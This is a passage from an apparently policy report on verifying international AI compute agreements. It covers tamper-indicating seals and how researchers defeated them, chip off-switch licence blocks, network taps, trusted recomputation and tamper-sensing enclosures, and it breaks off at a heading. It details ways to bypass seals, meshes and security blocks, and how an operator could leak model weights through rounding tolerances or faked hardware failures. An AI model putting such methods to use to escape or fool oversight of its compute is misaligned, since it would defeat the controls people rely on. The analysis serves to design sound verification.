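A team led by Johnston at Los Alamos National Laboratory, a US nuclear weapons laboratory, spent years trying to defeat seals. Defeating a seal means getting past it and leaving it, or a replacement, looking intact at the next inspection.

The team's record suggests that a suitable seal will be hard to buy off the shelf. In *Vulnerability assessment of passive tamper-indicating seals*, Los Alamos researchers defeated all 79 unpowered seals they examined. Johnston, Garcia and Pacheco (2002), in *Efficacy of Tamper Indicating Devices*, studied another 198 seals and demonstrated 289 attacks, at least one for each seal. The defeats took from three seconds to two hours and averaged four minutes, according to Los Alamos National Laboratory. On average, each extra dollar spent on a seal added less than a second to the time needed to defeat it. By 2005 the team had tested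 hundreds of seals, including at least 20 in nuclear use, and had defeated all of them with simple tools that almost anyone could obtain.

As a group, the electronic seals were no better than many of the mechanical ones. These results are about two decades old and come largely from one team that also designed the alternatives it recommends. But an accelerator's operator would have more money than the testers needed, more time to practise, and undisturbed possession of the sealed object.

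Inspectors are fallible too. Johnston's team asked 72 tamper-detection experts at a conference to identify which food and drug packages an undergraduate had opened, and they did no better than random guessing. In another trial, the team stamped clay with modern brass seals and forged copies of the impressions, using only materials available thousands of years ago. Volunteers trying to pick out the forgeries were wrong nearly a third of the time, and they called too many impressions fake even though the researchers had told them that fakes were a small minority. The copies were slightly smaller than the originals, which a side-by-side comparison would have revealed, but Johnston says that modern inspectors rarely have a genuine seal for reference. Consumer packaging and clay are easier targets than a fibre-optic seal with a photograph on file, but both trials suggest that an inspectorate should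 measure d with planted fakes before relying on it.

A more serious problem is that the arithmetic treats inspections as independent, when a flaw in a seal's design affects all of them at once. Suppose there is a 50% chance that the operator has an attack inspectors never notice, and a 50% chance that it has only attacks they always notice. The average value of d is still 0.5, but the chance of missing all 1,000 altered accelerators rises from 5% to about 50%, and more inspections of the same kind barely reduce it.

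An inspectorate could protect itself with a second test that does not depend on the seal. If laboratory examination always revealed an altered chip, dismantling 300 accelerators chosen at random would bring the chance of finding none of 1,000 altered ones back down to 5%. Each inspection would use up 0.3% of the fleet. Mixing several types of seal would also help, since the operator would have to find a flaw in each of them.

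### Defeating one seal and defeating thousands

Petrie and Aarne acknowledge that people have defeated Cold War seals, but argue that an operator would find it hard to do this undetected to a large fraction of a data centre's accelerators. They recommend layering several kinds of protection.

At four minutes a seal, one person could defeat 1,000 seals in 67 hours, so the labour alone would not stop an operator. Attacking the chips inside would take much longer, but the risk of detection is the stronger deterrent. To free 1,000 accelerators, an operator has to open 1,000 enclosures in view of cameras, account for the time each machine was out of service, trust everyone involved to keep quiet, and pass repeated sample inspections. Each additional device adds another chance of a mistake. An operator who needs only ten accelerators can choose them carefully, perhaps during genuine repairs.

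This makes the reply convincing for large-scale tampering, provided that the layers are independent. If the operator's staff fit the seals, run the cameras and write the maintenance log, one conspiracy could defeat all three. Johnston and Warner (2020) say in *Security Theater in Future Arms Control Regimes* that they frequently find measures in nuclear safeguards that look like security but do little to counter a determined adversary. Seals in a data centre would risk being another such measure if nobody had tried to defeat them.

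Better seals are possible. *Tamper-indicating seals for nuclear disarmament and hazardous waste management* (Johnston, 2001) notes that manufacturers seemed to have designed few seals for disarmament. The Los Alamos team found that simple changes to a seal, or to how people use it, can often improve it dramatically, but users almost never make them. *Design Vulnerability Assessments for Safeguards Sealing Systems* (Brockman, Johnston and colleagues, 2010) describes involving hostile testers in the design from the start. This costs more and takes longer, but avoids discovering a basic weakness after the design is finished. The process produced an improved adhesive label seal for the IAEA.

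Johnston and colleagues also propose an "anti-evidence" seal. A conventional seal has to store evidence of an intrusion until the next visit, which gives the intruder time to erase or hide it. An anti-evidence seal instead starts with a secret that only the inspectorate knows, and erases it on intrusion. The inspector then checks that the secret is still there. An intruder can copy the hardware but does not know what secret to put in the copy. One working prototype used less than $8 of parts. It showed the time of opening and a code for that minute, and the inspector reported both to headquarters, which also proved that the inspector had looked.

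The design removes several easy ways to cheat, including some that rely on the host's staff fitting the seal, but it loses some of the simplicity that made seals attractive. An electronic version needs power, and its secret is safe only if the sensor detects an intruder before they reach the memory. A tamper-responsive enclosure has the same weakness, although a false alarm from the seal leads to an inspector's visit rather than the loss of an accelerator.

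### Lost devices, refused access and open defiance

The easiest way for an operator to hide an altered accelerator is to not present it for inspection. If 160 accelerators in a fleet of 100,000 are altered, a sample of 600 will contain about one of them. The operator then has to explain only one missing device, which it could claim was lost, scrapped or sent for repair. The inspectorate can require the operator to report losses before sampling, hand over the remains of scrapped devices, and accept a failed inspection for any selected device it cannot present. The rules need some tolerance because honest operators will sometimes lose devices, but a careful cheat can keep the number of missing devices within that tolerance.

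Refusing access is harder to disguise, but outsiders may not know how to interpret it. The IAEA's director general said in September 2025 that military attacks on Iranian nuclear sites that June had led to a complete suspension of inspections in Iran. By November, the IAEA had inspected many of the undamaged facilities again but had not regained full access. The IAEA (2026) told Iran in January that, without declarations and access to the affected sites, it could not rule out the diversion of nuclear material. Iran replied that the attacks and continuing threats had made normal inspections legally untenable.

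The IAEA could not confirm that Iran was complying, but that did not show that Iran had cheated. Other governments had to decide how to respond to the uncertainty. Data centres could present the same problem after an attack, a fire or a diplomatic quarrel. Cameras do not avoid it, because they also need the host's permission. Asharq Al-Awsat's *IAEA Affirms Reinstalling Surveillance Cameras in Iran* reports that the agency began reinstalling cameras at several Iranian sites after a deal with the country's atomic energy organisation. A treaty on accelerators could specify how long an interruption may last before the other parties treat it as a violation.

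Even a cooperative operator has reasons to limit visits. Inspectors would work near machines that hold valuable models, so rival companies or intelligence services might try to recruit them. Johnston and colleagues complained in 2005 that the IAEA did little or no background checking on its staff. An AI inspectorate would need to vet its inspectors well enough to satisfy states that distrust one another.

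Seals do not restrain an operator who has stopped caring about discovery. If inspectors come once a month, a state can open its enclosures the day after they leave and have almost a month before the next inspection reveals it. Regular all-clear signals from the enclosures could cut that time to minutes, and Johnston and colleagues proposed such a system for nuclear cargo. The other parties would still need a way to respond before the state gained a decisive lead. Even an immediate warning may come too late when the state hosts a rival's model.

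## The case for building the protection into the chip

A disabling enclosure depends on its sensors detecting an intruder in time, while a seal is useful only if someone can still act on the evidence. In the flexHEG design, a single guarantee processor controls an accelerator that could compute without it. An attacker who gets past the enclosure therefore has to defeat only that processor, which Ansari calls a single point of failure. The alternative is to build the check into the circuits that do the arithmetic, and to repeat it so many times that nobody can remove it without wrecking the chip.

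*Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute*, by James Petrie, a co-author of the flexHEG reports, proposes spreading thousands of small circuits called security blocks through the compute die. Each block disables a piece of logic that the chip needs unless an outside authoriser, which might be a national regulator or a group of states, has recently approved the chip's use. The chip is designed to stop when approvals cease because nobody can reliably send an "off" signal to a stolen accelerator kept offline in a shielded room.

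### The firmware version

The design grew out of a cheaper proposal in *Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls Using A Firmware-Based Design* (Petrie, 2024), a licensing scheme that a chip maker could send out as a firmware update. Each licence is a small signed file that names one chip and allows it a set number of clock cycles. Petrie's example allows 10^15 cycles, or about a week at 1.7 GHz. When the cycles run out, the firmware stops the chip from computing until the owner supplies another licence.

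The approach was attractive because it could be deployed quickly. Petrie guessed that a proof of concept would take three months and a more robust version six, and that it could be deployed within a year, even to chips already sold. The chip would need secure boot, protected memory for recording used licences, and rollback protection, which stops the owner from reinstalling older firmware. NVIDIA's public documents suggested that the H100 had all three.

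But the scheme depends on one piece of code and a few shared components. Petrie concedes that the scheme is vulnerable to physical attack, though perhaps not to one that works reliably on thousands of chips. A mistake by the chip maker could be just as damaging. If the maker signs a release with a security flaw, owners still running an earlier release can install the flawed one and exploit it indefinitely.

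Recording used licences is also awkward, because the protected memory may have only tens or hundreds of spare bits. Petrie suggested a fallback in which the chip generates a random request each time it starts and waits for the regulator to sign it. The 2025 design does this in every block.

### One block's licence cycle

When the chip powers on, each block has a usage allowance of zero, so its logic cannot run. The block generates a nonce, a 128-bit random number for use only once. If a million chips had 10,000 blocks each, and every block received two licences a day for five years, the total would be about 36 trillion licences. Even then, the chance of a new nonce matching an earlier one would be roughly 1 in 10^25, so the operator gains nothing by keeping old licences.

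A controller on the chip collects the nonces and sends them to the authoriser, probably through the operator's own network. The authoriser signs each nonce with its private key, and the signed reply is the licence. The operator can carry these messages but can't forge them. Each block checks its licence with the authoriser's public key. If the signature matches the current nonce, the block adds a set amount to its allowance, then subtracts one for every operation it permits. When the allowance reaches zero, the block halts its logic until another licence arrives.

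The logic in a block can be very simple. *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* gives the example of a switch that sends data left if the first bit of its address is 0 and right if it is 1. Other blocks might handle part of an addition. A few stalled blocks would be enough to make the chip's results wrong.

Checking a signature requires no secret. The manufacturer wires the public key into the circuit, and an attacker who reads it gains nothing because it cannot be used to create licences. The attacker therefore has to alter the circuit or steal the private key from the authoriser. Stealing the key would be far more rewarding, because the thief could license every chip that accepts it without altering any of them. To reduce this risk, the authoriser could use different keys for different batches of chips and require several parties to cooperate in signing.

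Starting the allowance from zero at each power-up also avoids the problem with power cuts that forces some enclosures to carry batteries. If the allowance survived a power cut, the block would have to store it in permanent memory, and an operator might find a way to restore an earlier, larger value. Instead, an attacker who unplugs the chip to work on it loses whatever allowance was left.

Honest operators would also lose their licences in a power failure. A fleet of 100,000 accelerators, each with 10,000 separately licensed blocks, would then need a billion new signatures, all from the few machines trusted with the private key. Licences that last for days would help during a network failure, but they would still be lost when the power failed.

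An operator could still save up permitted use by leaving a chip idle, as long as it stayed powered on. The same is true of the cycle counting considered for flexHEG.

### How many blocks an attacker has to defeat

A compact signature checker takes about 9,000 logic gates, or 36,000 transistors at four per gate, and the whole block is supposed to need fewer than 40,000 transistors. At 40,000 each, 10,000 blocks would use 400 million transistors, which is 0.5% of the 80 billion in an H100 and about 0.1% of the 336 billion in a Rubin GPU.

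*Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* claims that building the protection into the chip reverses the usual security problem, in which a defender must stop every attack and an attacker needs only one to succeed. Here the attacker must get past the security blocks without damaging the chip, and the defense works if enough blocks survive to spoil the computation.

If an attacker has a 99.9% chance of safely bypassing each block, and the attempts are independent, they would bypass all the blocks on about 37% of chips with 1,000 blocks each. With 10,000 blocks per chip, they would succeed on only about one chip in 22,000. Editing that many circuits would also take a lot of machine time.

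The design also tries to make each attempt harder. The smallest features on advanced chips are finer than most common focused ion beams can resolve, and designers can place the security transistors right beside the logic they control, so that an attacker's slip damages both. Blocks can run their checks at random times, which makes it hard to disrupt them all with one voltage glitch.

The reversal is less secure than it looks, though, because the number of blocks an attacker must defeat depends on where the blocks are. That number is all of them according to the paper's introduction, but a majority according to its description of the design. A GPU contains many similar cores, and manufacturers routinely sell GPUs with some faulty cores switched off. If each block affects only its own core, an attacker who frees half the cores may get half the accelerator's computing power. In the example above,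 if the attacker had to defeat only 5,000 blocks, the success rate would rise from one in 22,000 to about one in 150.

The blocks would therefore also have to control paths that the whole chip shares. Petrie recommends auditing the layout to confirm that several blocks control each path, since an operator could otherwise rewrite its software to use only uncontrolled paths. Without a layout for a real accelerator, nobody can say how many blocks an attacker would need to defeat.

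The arithmetic also fails if the blocks share a flaw. If a glitch can wrongly increase the allowance in one block, it can probably do the same in every copy, and the attacker may not need to edit any circuits. Having 10,000 blocks would then be little better than having one, and the manufacturer could not repair hardwired logic in chips it had already sold.

Petrie proposes keeping the blocks simple enough to verify mathematically and putting several independently designed types on each chip. Some could use signature methods that resist quantum computers. Others could replace the random number generator with a permanent counter, share a secret key with the authoriser, or avoid cryptography by demanding 50 bits at a time from a stored secret of 10,000 bits. An attacker would need to find a separate flaw in each type. But some of these types rely on stored secrets, which the main design avoids.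 Giving every block a different secret would at least prevent an attacker from using one stolen secret to unlock the other blocks.

### Whether the blocks are too small to defend

Judging by what protection requires in smartcards and payment terminals, Ansari doubts that 40,000 transistors leave enough room for it. Small cryptographic circuits can leak secrets through side channels such as power use or electromagnetic emissions, and attackers can buy equipment to measure these. A voltage glitch can corrupt the licence check or the allowance counter. The defences include glitch detectors, calculations that always take the same time, and random masking of intermediate values. An enclosure lets designers concentrate their defences in one hardened perimeter.

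The side-channel part of this objection applies mainly to the variants that store secrets. The main block holds no secret, so masking its calculations would protect little. Glitches are a more serious concern, because an attacker can corrupt a counter without knowing a secret. The signature checker leaves only about 4,000 transistors for the random number generator, the counter, the essential logic and any glitch detector or backup counter.

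That is a reason to make the blocks bigger rather than to abandon them. Tripling their size would raise their share of an H100's transistors from 0.5% to 1.5%, or the designer could keep the share at 0.5% by using only about 3,300 of the larger blocks. Ansari's point about power and design effort is harder to answer because there are no measurements from a working chip. *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* acknowledges that fitting thousands of blocks into the layout could complicate the design, and that faulty blocks could stop legitimate work.

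### What a licence controls

The blocks control whether a chip may run, but they do not show what it ran. An authoriser could use them to roughly limit total computation by withholding further licences. But a state that had promised to leave a model's safeguards alone could remove those safeguards on 160 fully licensed accelerators while every block worked as intended. The blocks would not prevent that state from stealing the weights either.

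Petrie leaves two possible remedies to future work. One is a licence that permits only particular weights or approved workloads. The other is a log in which each block attests to the computations it allowed. For an outsider to trust a block's signature on that log, the block needs its own private key, which would again give an attacker something to steal.

The main design is better suited to keeping large numbers of accelerators out of the wrong hands. It is meant primarily to stop a secret non-government project that has perhaps $1 billion to spend and wants to unlock at least 10,000 chips. Withstanding a state that attacks openly is a more ambitious goal. In either case, the blocks could stop smuggled accelerators from working without anyone having to find them, which inspectors cannot do.

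### What chip makers have adopted

Like antifuses, the blocks would need a new generation of chips, which would delay them by several years. Ansari classes embedded off-switches as requiring research and development, meaning that they are technically plausible but lack working prototypes.

In *FLI’s President and CEO on Trump’s support for an AI ‘kill switch’* (2026), Anthony Aguirre says the Future of Life Institute, a campaign group, has prototyped hardware-level shutdown. He gives no technical details and compares it with security features that AI chips already have, so the prototype may not use embedded blocks. Petrie now works at the institute, and the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *James Petrie* profile lists building hardware-level off-switches among his current projects.

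As of early December 2026, no chip maker appears to have adopted either the firmware scheme or the embedded blocks. The industry already licenses some hardware features, since Intel sells processors with features that customers pay to unlock. NVIDIA has instead chosen to check where its chips are. When it introduced its opt-in location software in December 2025, it stressed that there was "no kill switch", as Geo News' *New Nvidia software to help trace AI chips' location* reports. A year later, it said it would require some overseas cloud providers to use a tool that verifies the location and identity of their chips. The tool covers more than 100,000 GPUs, according to CBS News' *Nvidia expands chip export controls and tracking as Jensen Huang faces lawmakers*.

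American legislators have mostly focused on location too. The Chip Security Act was still before Congress in December, according to The Korea Times' *Jensen Huang acknowledges Nvidia chip smuggling in bruising Senate hearing* (2026). It would help the government find diverted chips but not disable them, and CSIS's *The Architecture of AI Leadership* notes that the draft prohibits features that could disable a chip without due process. Even so, the semiconductor industry's trade association called the bill's requirements untested and possibly unworkable.

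Infobae's *Nvidia dijo en privado a un congresista que sí puede rastrear sus* (2026) reports that Bill Foster, a congressman and former chip designer, plans a 2027 bill that would require every advanced processor to verify a licence in order to operate. Firmware would be the quicker way to comply, and Petrie designed the 2024 licences so that regulators could keep the same approval process when more secure chips arrived.

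## The case for keeping verification hardware apart from the accelerator

Firmware licences and embedded blocks put governance hardware on a chip designed mainly for speed. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, expect on-chip mechanisms to have irreparable design flaws without a major effort to prevent them. They favour several independent kinds of verification, two of which use separate devices that monitor the accelerator from outside. These devices can be much simpler than an accelerator, and an inspectorate can replace a flawed one without discarding the machine it monitors.

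### Why the accelerator is a poor place for security

Tighter security can slow a chip or delay its release, while customers pay for speed. One hardware security expert told Baker and colleagues that it is very difficult to convince chip companies to give up performance for security. Several experts recommended reserving a region of the chip for security alone, but NVIDIA's GPUs handle security on a processor that also has other functions. An update can repair some of the firmware after manufacture, but it cannot change the circuits or any boot code in read-only memory.

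Intel counted 55 vulnerabilities that researchers and companies discovered in 2024 in its own and AMD's confidential-computing and root-of-trust technologies, or about one a week. The count doesn't measure how serious the flaws were or how many the makers could patch, and a company that searches harder will find more. But it suggests that these technologies still contain many flaws after years of commercial use, and accelerators have had confidential computing for a much shorter time.

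Replacing flawed chips would be expensive. Baker and colleagues calculate that 4 million H100s at $30,000 each would cost $120 billion. An operator could avoid most of this cost by waiting until the chips were due for replacement anyway, but the flawed chips would then stay in use for years. By comparison, Cankaya estimates in *The Fundamentals and Feasibility of Secure Network Taps* that recording devices for the optical links inside a data centre would cost 0.2–1.5% as much as the data centre. At that rate, replacing a flawed generation of recorders for $120 billion of hardware would cost at most $1.8 billion.

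If on-chip security worked, it would give the most precise evidence available, because it could log code and data directly. Baker and colleagues say that existing features may turn out to be secure enough. They also acknowledge that dedicated security devices have a poor record of their own, so moving the check off the chip makes the security problem easier but doesn't solve it.

### Recording first and recomputing later

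The operator first declares which models, code and data it is using. A network tap then records what the accelerators send and receive by copying the traffic on the cable without interrupting it. On optical fibre, the tap can be just a splitter that diverts part of the light.

The tap computes a hash of each piece of data, adds the time and a signature, and sends only the hashes to the inspectorate. The operator keeps the data. If the operator later substitutes more innocent data, its hash will not match the one the inspectorate holds.

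The inspectorate later picks some hashes at random and asks for the data behind them. The operator enters it into a trusted cluster, a small group of computers that both sides have helped to secure. The cluster checks the data against the hashes, reruns the declared computation and compares the result with the recorded output. It releases only an agreed answer, such as pass or fail. If the operator had secretly served its users an altered model, the declared model would not reproduce the recorded outputs.

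*Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś et al., 2026) calculates that 3,200 random checks have a 96% chance of exposing an operator who misreports 0.1% of its records. The same arithmetic applies to inspecting seals, but checking records doesn't require the inspectorate to send anyone to look at 3,200 accelerators. The operator also cannot hide a record the way it might hide an accelerator, because the inspectorate already holds its hash.

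Training needs more detailed records, since the finished weights depend on millions of intermediate results. *Trusting What You Cannot See* (2026) describes a system that divides a fine-tuning run into blocks, each covering a few layers of the model and a few training steps. It saves the values at the edges of each block so that a checker can recompute everything inside. Xia, Xu and Wang (2026), in *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI*, report that the system adds 11–36% overhead to training. For a 14-billion-parameter model, it stores 179–304 gigabytes for every 2,048 training samples.

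That system recomputes in trusted hardware. Zero-knowledge proofs would avoid the need for such hardware, but they are too slow for now, so someone has to build a computer that both sides trust. Xia and colleagues report that proving one step of a low-compute form of fine-tuning takes two to four minutes, about a thousand times longer than the step itself.

### Why the trusted cluster can be small and slow

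The trusted cluster only has to recompute samples. Rechecking 0.1% of the work of 100,000 accelerators would take the computing power of 100 of them, or of 1,000 chips that are each a tenth as fast. The inspectorate could also use fewer chips and wait longer for the answers. It can therefore choose older chips or ones from its own suppliers, even if they are too slow for any commercial buyer.

Baker and colleagues recommend that the devices in the operator's data centre use open designs, as simple as possible, which both sides have examined and perhaps developed together. The trusted cluster could be outside the data centre. Ansari describes an earlier proposal by Yonadav Shavit for a neutral cluster on which the two parties would run their checks.

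The drawback of using a different chip is that the recomputed answer may not match exactly, because chips round numbers slightly differently. If the inspectorate tolerates small differences, the operator can hide information in them. Cankaya and colleagues estimate the leak at about 0.1 bits per token, the small chunk of text a language model produces at each step. At that rate, 200,000 GPUs each producing 2,000 tokens a second could leak 40 megabits a second, enough to smuggle out a one-terabyte model in under three days.

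The inspectorate could avoid the mismatch by recomputing on the same type of chip with the same software settings, a method that can already reproduce a model's output bit for bit. The trusted cluster would then contain the untrusted accelerator, though the inspectorate would control the room, the network and the other components around it. Imitating the accelerator in software would also avoid the mismatch, but one expert told Baker and colleagues that it would cost around 10,000 times more. Old or slow hardware can therefore catch an operator that runs the wrong model, but it is less useful against one that leaks the right model a little at a time.

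### What still needs physical protection

The tap needs protection because it holds a signing key and an operator could replace the tap with a device that signs false records. Baker and colleagues suggest tamper-evident enclosures and routine inspection of a random sample, so all the difficulties with seals apply here too. But the enclosure is easier to design because a tap needs less power and cooling than an accelerator.

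The operator worries that the inspectorate's tap might be a spying device. In the design by Cankaya and colleagues, a second splitter gives the operator a copy of everything the tap sends out, so the operator can recompute the hashes and confirm that nothing else is leaving. When the device needs random numbers, each side commits to a number before either reveals one, and the device combines the two so that neither side controls the result. Each party can therefore rely on its own electronics and the behaviour of light in a glass fibre, without having to trust a processor that the other made.

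The cables are harder to protect because the scheme fails if data can leave the building any other way, such as through a hidden radio, signals on the power line or even heat. Cankaya's *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification* proposes continuously monitoring the cabling, the perimeter, radio and sound emissions, and everyone who enters. Seals and physically unclonable functions would be extra layers, because Cankaya doubts that anyone will soon be able to guarantee protection against a highly capable state without guarding the hardware.

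The trusted cluster stores the operator's secrets on the inspectorate's computers, so each side needs to guard it against the other. Baker and colleagues would let the inspectorate supply, secure and operate the computers inside, while someone the operator trusts controls an outer room. That person would block stray radio signals, check the information that leaves and make sure nobody walks out with a storage device.

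### From one chip to a whole building

*Verification for International AI Governance*, an Oxford report by Harack, Trager and colleagues, treats the size of the enclosure as a design choice. The boundary can surround one chip, a server, a rack or a building. The same choice arises for taps, because a tap captures only what crosses the boundary.

A tap at the edge of each chip would capture the most traffic. But the hardware that carries traffic between accelerators is often proprietary or packaged with the chip, so someone would have to redesign it to add the tap. Complete coverage might also take millions of devices.

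Links between racks are easier to tap than links inside a rack because they are usually optical. The short links inside a rack are mostly copper, which a passive splitter cannot tap. In a feasibility note, Cankaya expects tapping copper to be complex and costly, with at least a year before manufacturing could start. Fine-tuning that would occupy 160 H100s for 54 days would occupy 72 of them for about 120 days, and newer GPUs for less time. An operator could therefore fine-tune away a model's safeguards inside one 72-GPU rack, and taps between racks would not detect the data exchanged between its GPUs.

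Only a few fibres need tapping at the edge of the building, and Cankaya puts the cost of doing so at less than 0.01% of the data centre's. These taps record nothing that happens inside, but an altered model is of little use to outsiders until its answers leave the building, and the taps record those. The operator might still get a short answer out by faking hardware failures, which Cankaya and colleagues calculate could carry about 1,000 bits a day, or roughly 125 characters of text. That is too little to steal a model but enough to report the result of a secret computation.

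Enlarging the boundary also changes what each side has to trust. A sealed chip sits in the operator's hands between inspections, so the inspectorate has to believe that its sensors or seals would withstand a laboratory attack. If the boundary is a building, guards from rival states can watch the same door and each other. Spotting a person, a cable or a crate is a more familiar task than spotting a nanometre-scale cut. A building also leaves room for ordinary repairs. However, an operator who gets past the guards can reach every accelerator inside, and the host state can expel the guards.

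The number of sites to guard also matters. Harack and colleagues deliberately assume that developers will be able to train large models across many small data centres with little loss of efficiency, and that treaties may cover secret military and intelligence work. Under those assumptions, guarding every site would be expensive and politically difficult. They still think states could verify rules on data-centre computing after about five years of serious effort, though not today. One route they describe combines narrow-purpose verification hardware in each data centre with a single data centre that the parties verify together.

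### False readings and open cheating

The two approaches are similar. Baker and colleagues class flexHEG as a strong form of network tap because its guarantee processor also examines traffic from outside the chip. The main difference is that flexHEG seals the accelerator and the device that checks it in the same enclosure.

A good reason to support flexHEG is that an operator can give an outside device false or incomplete data. A tap records real traffic, but it cannot show whether the accelerators did extra work between messages. An operator who declares that a six-hour job takes eight hours can use the other two for something else. Baker and colleagues would look for such gaps by comparing the declared work with power use and with how fast the job should run. They concede that these estimates are imprecise and work best when a small amount of undeclared computing does not matter.

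That condition holds for a limit on large training runs. Baker and colleagues define their subject as the use of thousands of chips for months, and 160 accelerators fall well below that scale. But it would be hard to verify a promise about safeguards with off-chip devices unless they could account for nearly every GPU in the building.

The other reply is that a tap, like a seal, can reveal a violation but cannot prevent one. Cankaya's design assumes a covert adversary, so it would not stop a state that openly expels inspectors and tries to read a rival's weights from memory. For a controlled deployment, off-chip verification can therefore supplement an enclosure around the accelerator but not replace it.

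### Prototypes and tests

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit, reports in *De-risking Interconnect Limits for AI Verification* that Ulyssean built a prototype network tap in 2025 and Amodo built one in 2026. MIRI also studies a simpler approach based only on how much data moves between groups of chips and how fast. It found in experiments that bandwidth limits distinguish training from inference, the ordinary running of a finished model. This could help when a state has promised to do no more than run a rival's model, although a limit between racks would not stop fine-tuning within a single rack.

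Cankaya and colleagues have a detailed design for a tap at the building's edge but have not validated it in hardware. Their software simulation handled about 39 megabits a second, while a typical link there carries 100 gigabits, roughly 2,500 times as much. They argue that the gap can be closed because other teams have built devices that clean up traffic at the full rate and stock exchanges already use fast taps to record trades, but none of those devices had to satisfy two rival states at once.

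*Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (Kimpson, 2026) reports the most direct test of an outside sensor. Kimpson placed a coil around a GPU's supply cable and recorded the current for 23.4 hours while the GPU was idle, training or running inference. A detector that had learned only the permitted patterns, idling and inference, flagged at least 99.9% of the time windows that contained forbidden training, even when the training was disguised in one of five ways.

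The detector needs no examples of cheating, which is useful because an inspectorate cannot predict every way an operator might disguise forbidden work. It needs a recording that covers all the permitted work and nothing else. When Kimpson left idling out of the recording, the detector raised an alarm during 99.97% of declared idle time, so the mistake was obvious. But if the recording secretly included training, the detector could miss later training without raising any alarm on declared work. An inspectorate would therefore have to supervise the recording and protect the coil afterwards.

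Lucid Computing's *Building an adversarial testbed for AI verification in Europe* summarises a status report in which Amodo describes significant progress on the algorithms for recomputing and classifying workloads. Amodo rates the security of the recomputing servers, the installation of taps, and physical security and audits as "not on track". Nobody had yet started red-teaming the recomputation.

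## Whether an enclosure can detect a skilled intruder

A tamper-responsive enclosure is only as reliable as its sensors, whether it surrounds a network tap or an accelerator. A sensor can miss an intruder or raise a false alarm. Making it more sensitive reduces misses but usually increases false alarms.

In a fleet of 100,000 accelerators, one false alarm per accelerator every ten years would mean 10,000 a year, or about 27 a day. If each alarm erased some keys, technicians would have to restore keys every day. If each alarm destroyed the chip, the operator would lose a tenth of the fleet every year. Adding sensors makes even that rate harder to achieve. With ten independent sensors per accelerator, any of which could trigger the response, each sensor would have to average a century between false alarms.

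### Conductive meshes

Banks keep their most important keys in hardware security modules, which are small computers that do cryptography without letting the keys out. The better ones have a conductive mesh in the enclosure wall, made of a long, thin track that zigzags back and forth. A circuit inside continuously measures the track's electrical resistance. If a drill cuts the track or a probe connects two parts of it, the resistance changes and the module erases its keys.

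The width and spacing of the tracks largely determine how small a hole the mesh can detect. Immler, Obermaier and colleagues compare two commercial modules in *Secure Physical Enclosures from Covers with Tamper-Resistance*. IBM's module had a flexible envelope, with at most 0.3 mm between tracks on its most sensitive layer. The tracks covered four layers without visible gaps, their layout varied between devices, and a hard resin surrounded them. HP's Atalla module was much simpler, with tracks and gaps 1 mm wide and no variation in layout.

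A mesh can also miss an attacker who bypasses part of it without breaking the circuit. Götte and Scheuermann (2022), in *Can't Touch This*, calculate that disabling a 5 mm square of a 100 mm square mesh would change its resistance by only about 0.25%. To detect this, the monitoring circuit must be able to measure a change that small, and the mesh's resistance must not drift by a similar amount as it warms up. On a mesh 500 mm square, closer to the size of a server board, disabling the same area would change the resistance by only 0.01%. A designer could divide a large mesh into sections and measure each one separately, but this would require more wiring and more circuits that could fail.

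Some enclosures measure capacitance instead of resistance. Capacitance is the amount of charge that neighbouring conductors hold at a given voltage. A foreign object can change it without cutting anything, so this method can detect some intrusions that a resistance measurement would miss, but it needs more delicate electronics.

Customers must handle the modules carefully because ordinary conditions can trigger a false alarm. IBM specified its 4765 module for operation only between 10 and 35 °C. According to Immler and colleagues, such modules typically travel by priority shipping in insulated boxes with gel packs, because heat or vibration could set off the alarm. In *Tamper Resistance*, a chapter of a security engineering textbook, Ross Anderson reports buying modules on eBay that no longer worked when they arrived. Aircraft holds can reach −40 °C, which would cause a module that treats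 extreme cold as an attack to erase itself.

A mesh detects only attempts to get through it, so it cannot detect someone outside measuring the electromagnetic signals or power fluctuations that a computation produces. IBM's 4758, the leading security module for banks in the early 2000s, therefore had solid aluminium shielding inside its mesh and a filter on its power supply.

### Enclosures that generate their own key

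An ordinary mesh needs a battery to keep working when the power is off. Immler and colleagues avoid the battery by turning the mesh into a physically unclonable function, or PUF.

At the factory, a circuit under the cover measures the capacitances between the tracks. These capacitances differ slightly from one cover to another. The circuit derives a key from them, stores error-correction data and discards the key. Whenever the device starts, the circuit checks for broken or joined tracks, measures the capacitances again, and uses the stored data to correct small differences. If it recovers the original key, the device can decrypt its sensitive data and start working. If someone has drilled through the cover, the measurements should differ too much from the original ones to produce the key.

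The prototype covers were 140 mm square and made with ordinary flexible circuit-board technology. The team evaluated 115 of them and reports that the statistics, environmental tests and physical attacks support the design. It aimed to detect holes of 0.3 mm or more, reasoning that an attacker would need several holes of that size, or a single hole of 3 to 6 mm, for a useful attack. It did not consider smaller holes, and it dismissed removing the whole cover as impractical.

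The team also aimed for a level of security that is modest by the standards of a treaty, comparable to level 3 of FIPS 140-2, one below the top rating. It accepted that some attack will always be possible and that what matters is how much effort the attack takes.

The cover's capacitances change with temperature and age, so the stored data has to correct for those changes. But the more change it can correct, the more damage an attacker can do before the key is lost. *The Wiretap Channel for Capacitive PUF-Based Security Enclosures* (2022) calls this conflict between reliability and security a dilemma. CCC's *Physical unclonable functions* (2019), a talk by a researcher who was finishing a dissertation on these enclosures, lists ageing among the problems that need additional measures. Such a cover would be difficult to use on an accelerator because an accelerator's temperature changes with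 its workload.

A PUF can recover from some false alarms. If it fails to produce its key on a hot day, it may produce the key after cooling down, whereas a battery-backed module that erases its key cannot recover it. The designer gives up this advantage if a failed check also blows fuses or destroys the chip.

A PUF may take seconds to produce its key. This delay becomes a problem once the device is running, because the key is then in working memory and travels along internal wires. If the enclosure's only defence were to re-derive the key every few seconds, an attacker with automated tools might reach those wires between checks.

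Immler and colleagues use a physical unclonable function (PUF) to protect the device when it is off and active sensors to monitor the cover while it runs. O'Gara and colleagues recommend exploring the same combination. Petrie and Aarne also suggest placing the sensitive wires where nobody can reach them without first destroying the PUF.

Even if a sensor detects an intruder within milliseconds, only cutting the power to the memory may not erase the keys in time. Anderson notes that ordinary memory chips can hold their contents for several seconds after losing power if they are cold enough, and for minutes at the temperature of liquid nitrogen. Keys that stay in the same memory for years can also leave a permanent imprint. In one security module, about 90% of the relevant bits returned to their old values when the power came back, which was enough to recover the keys.

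### Radio sensing

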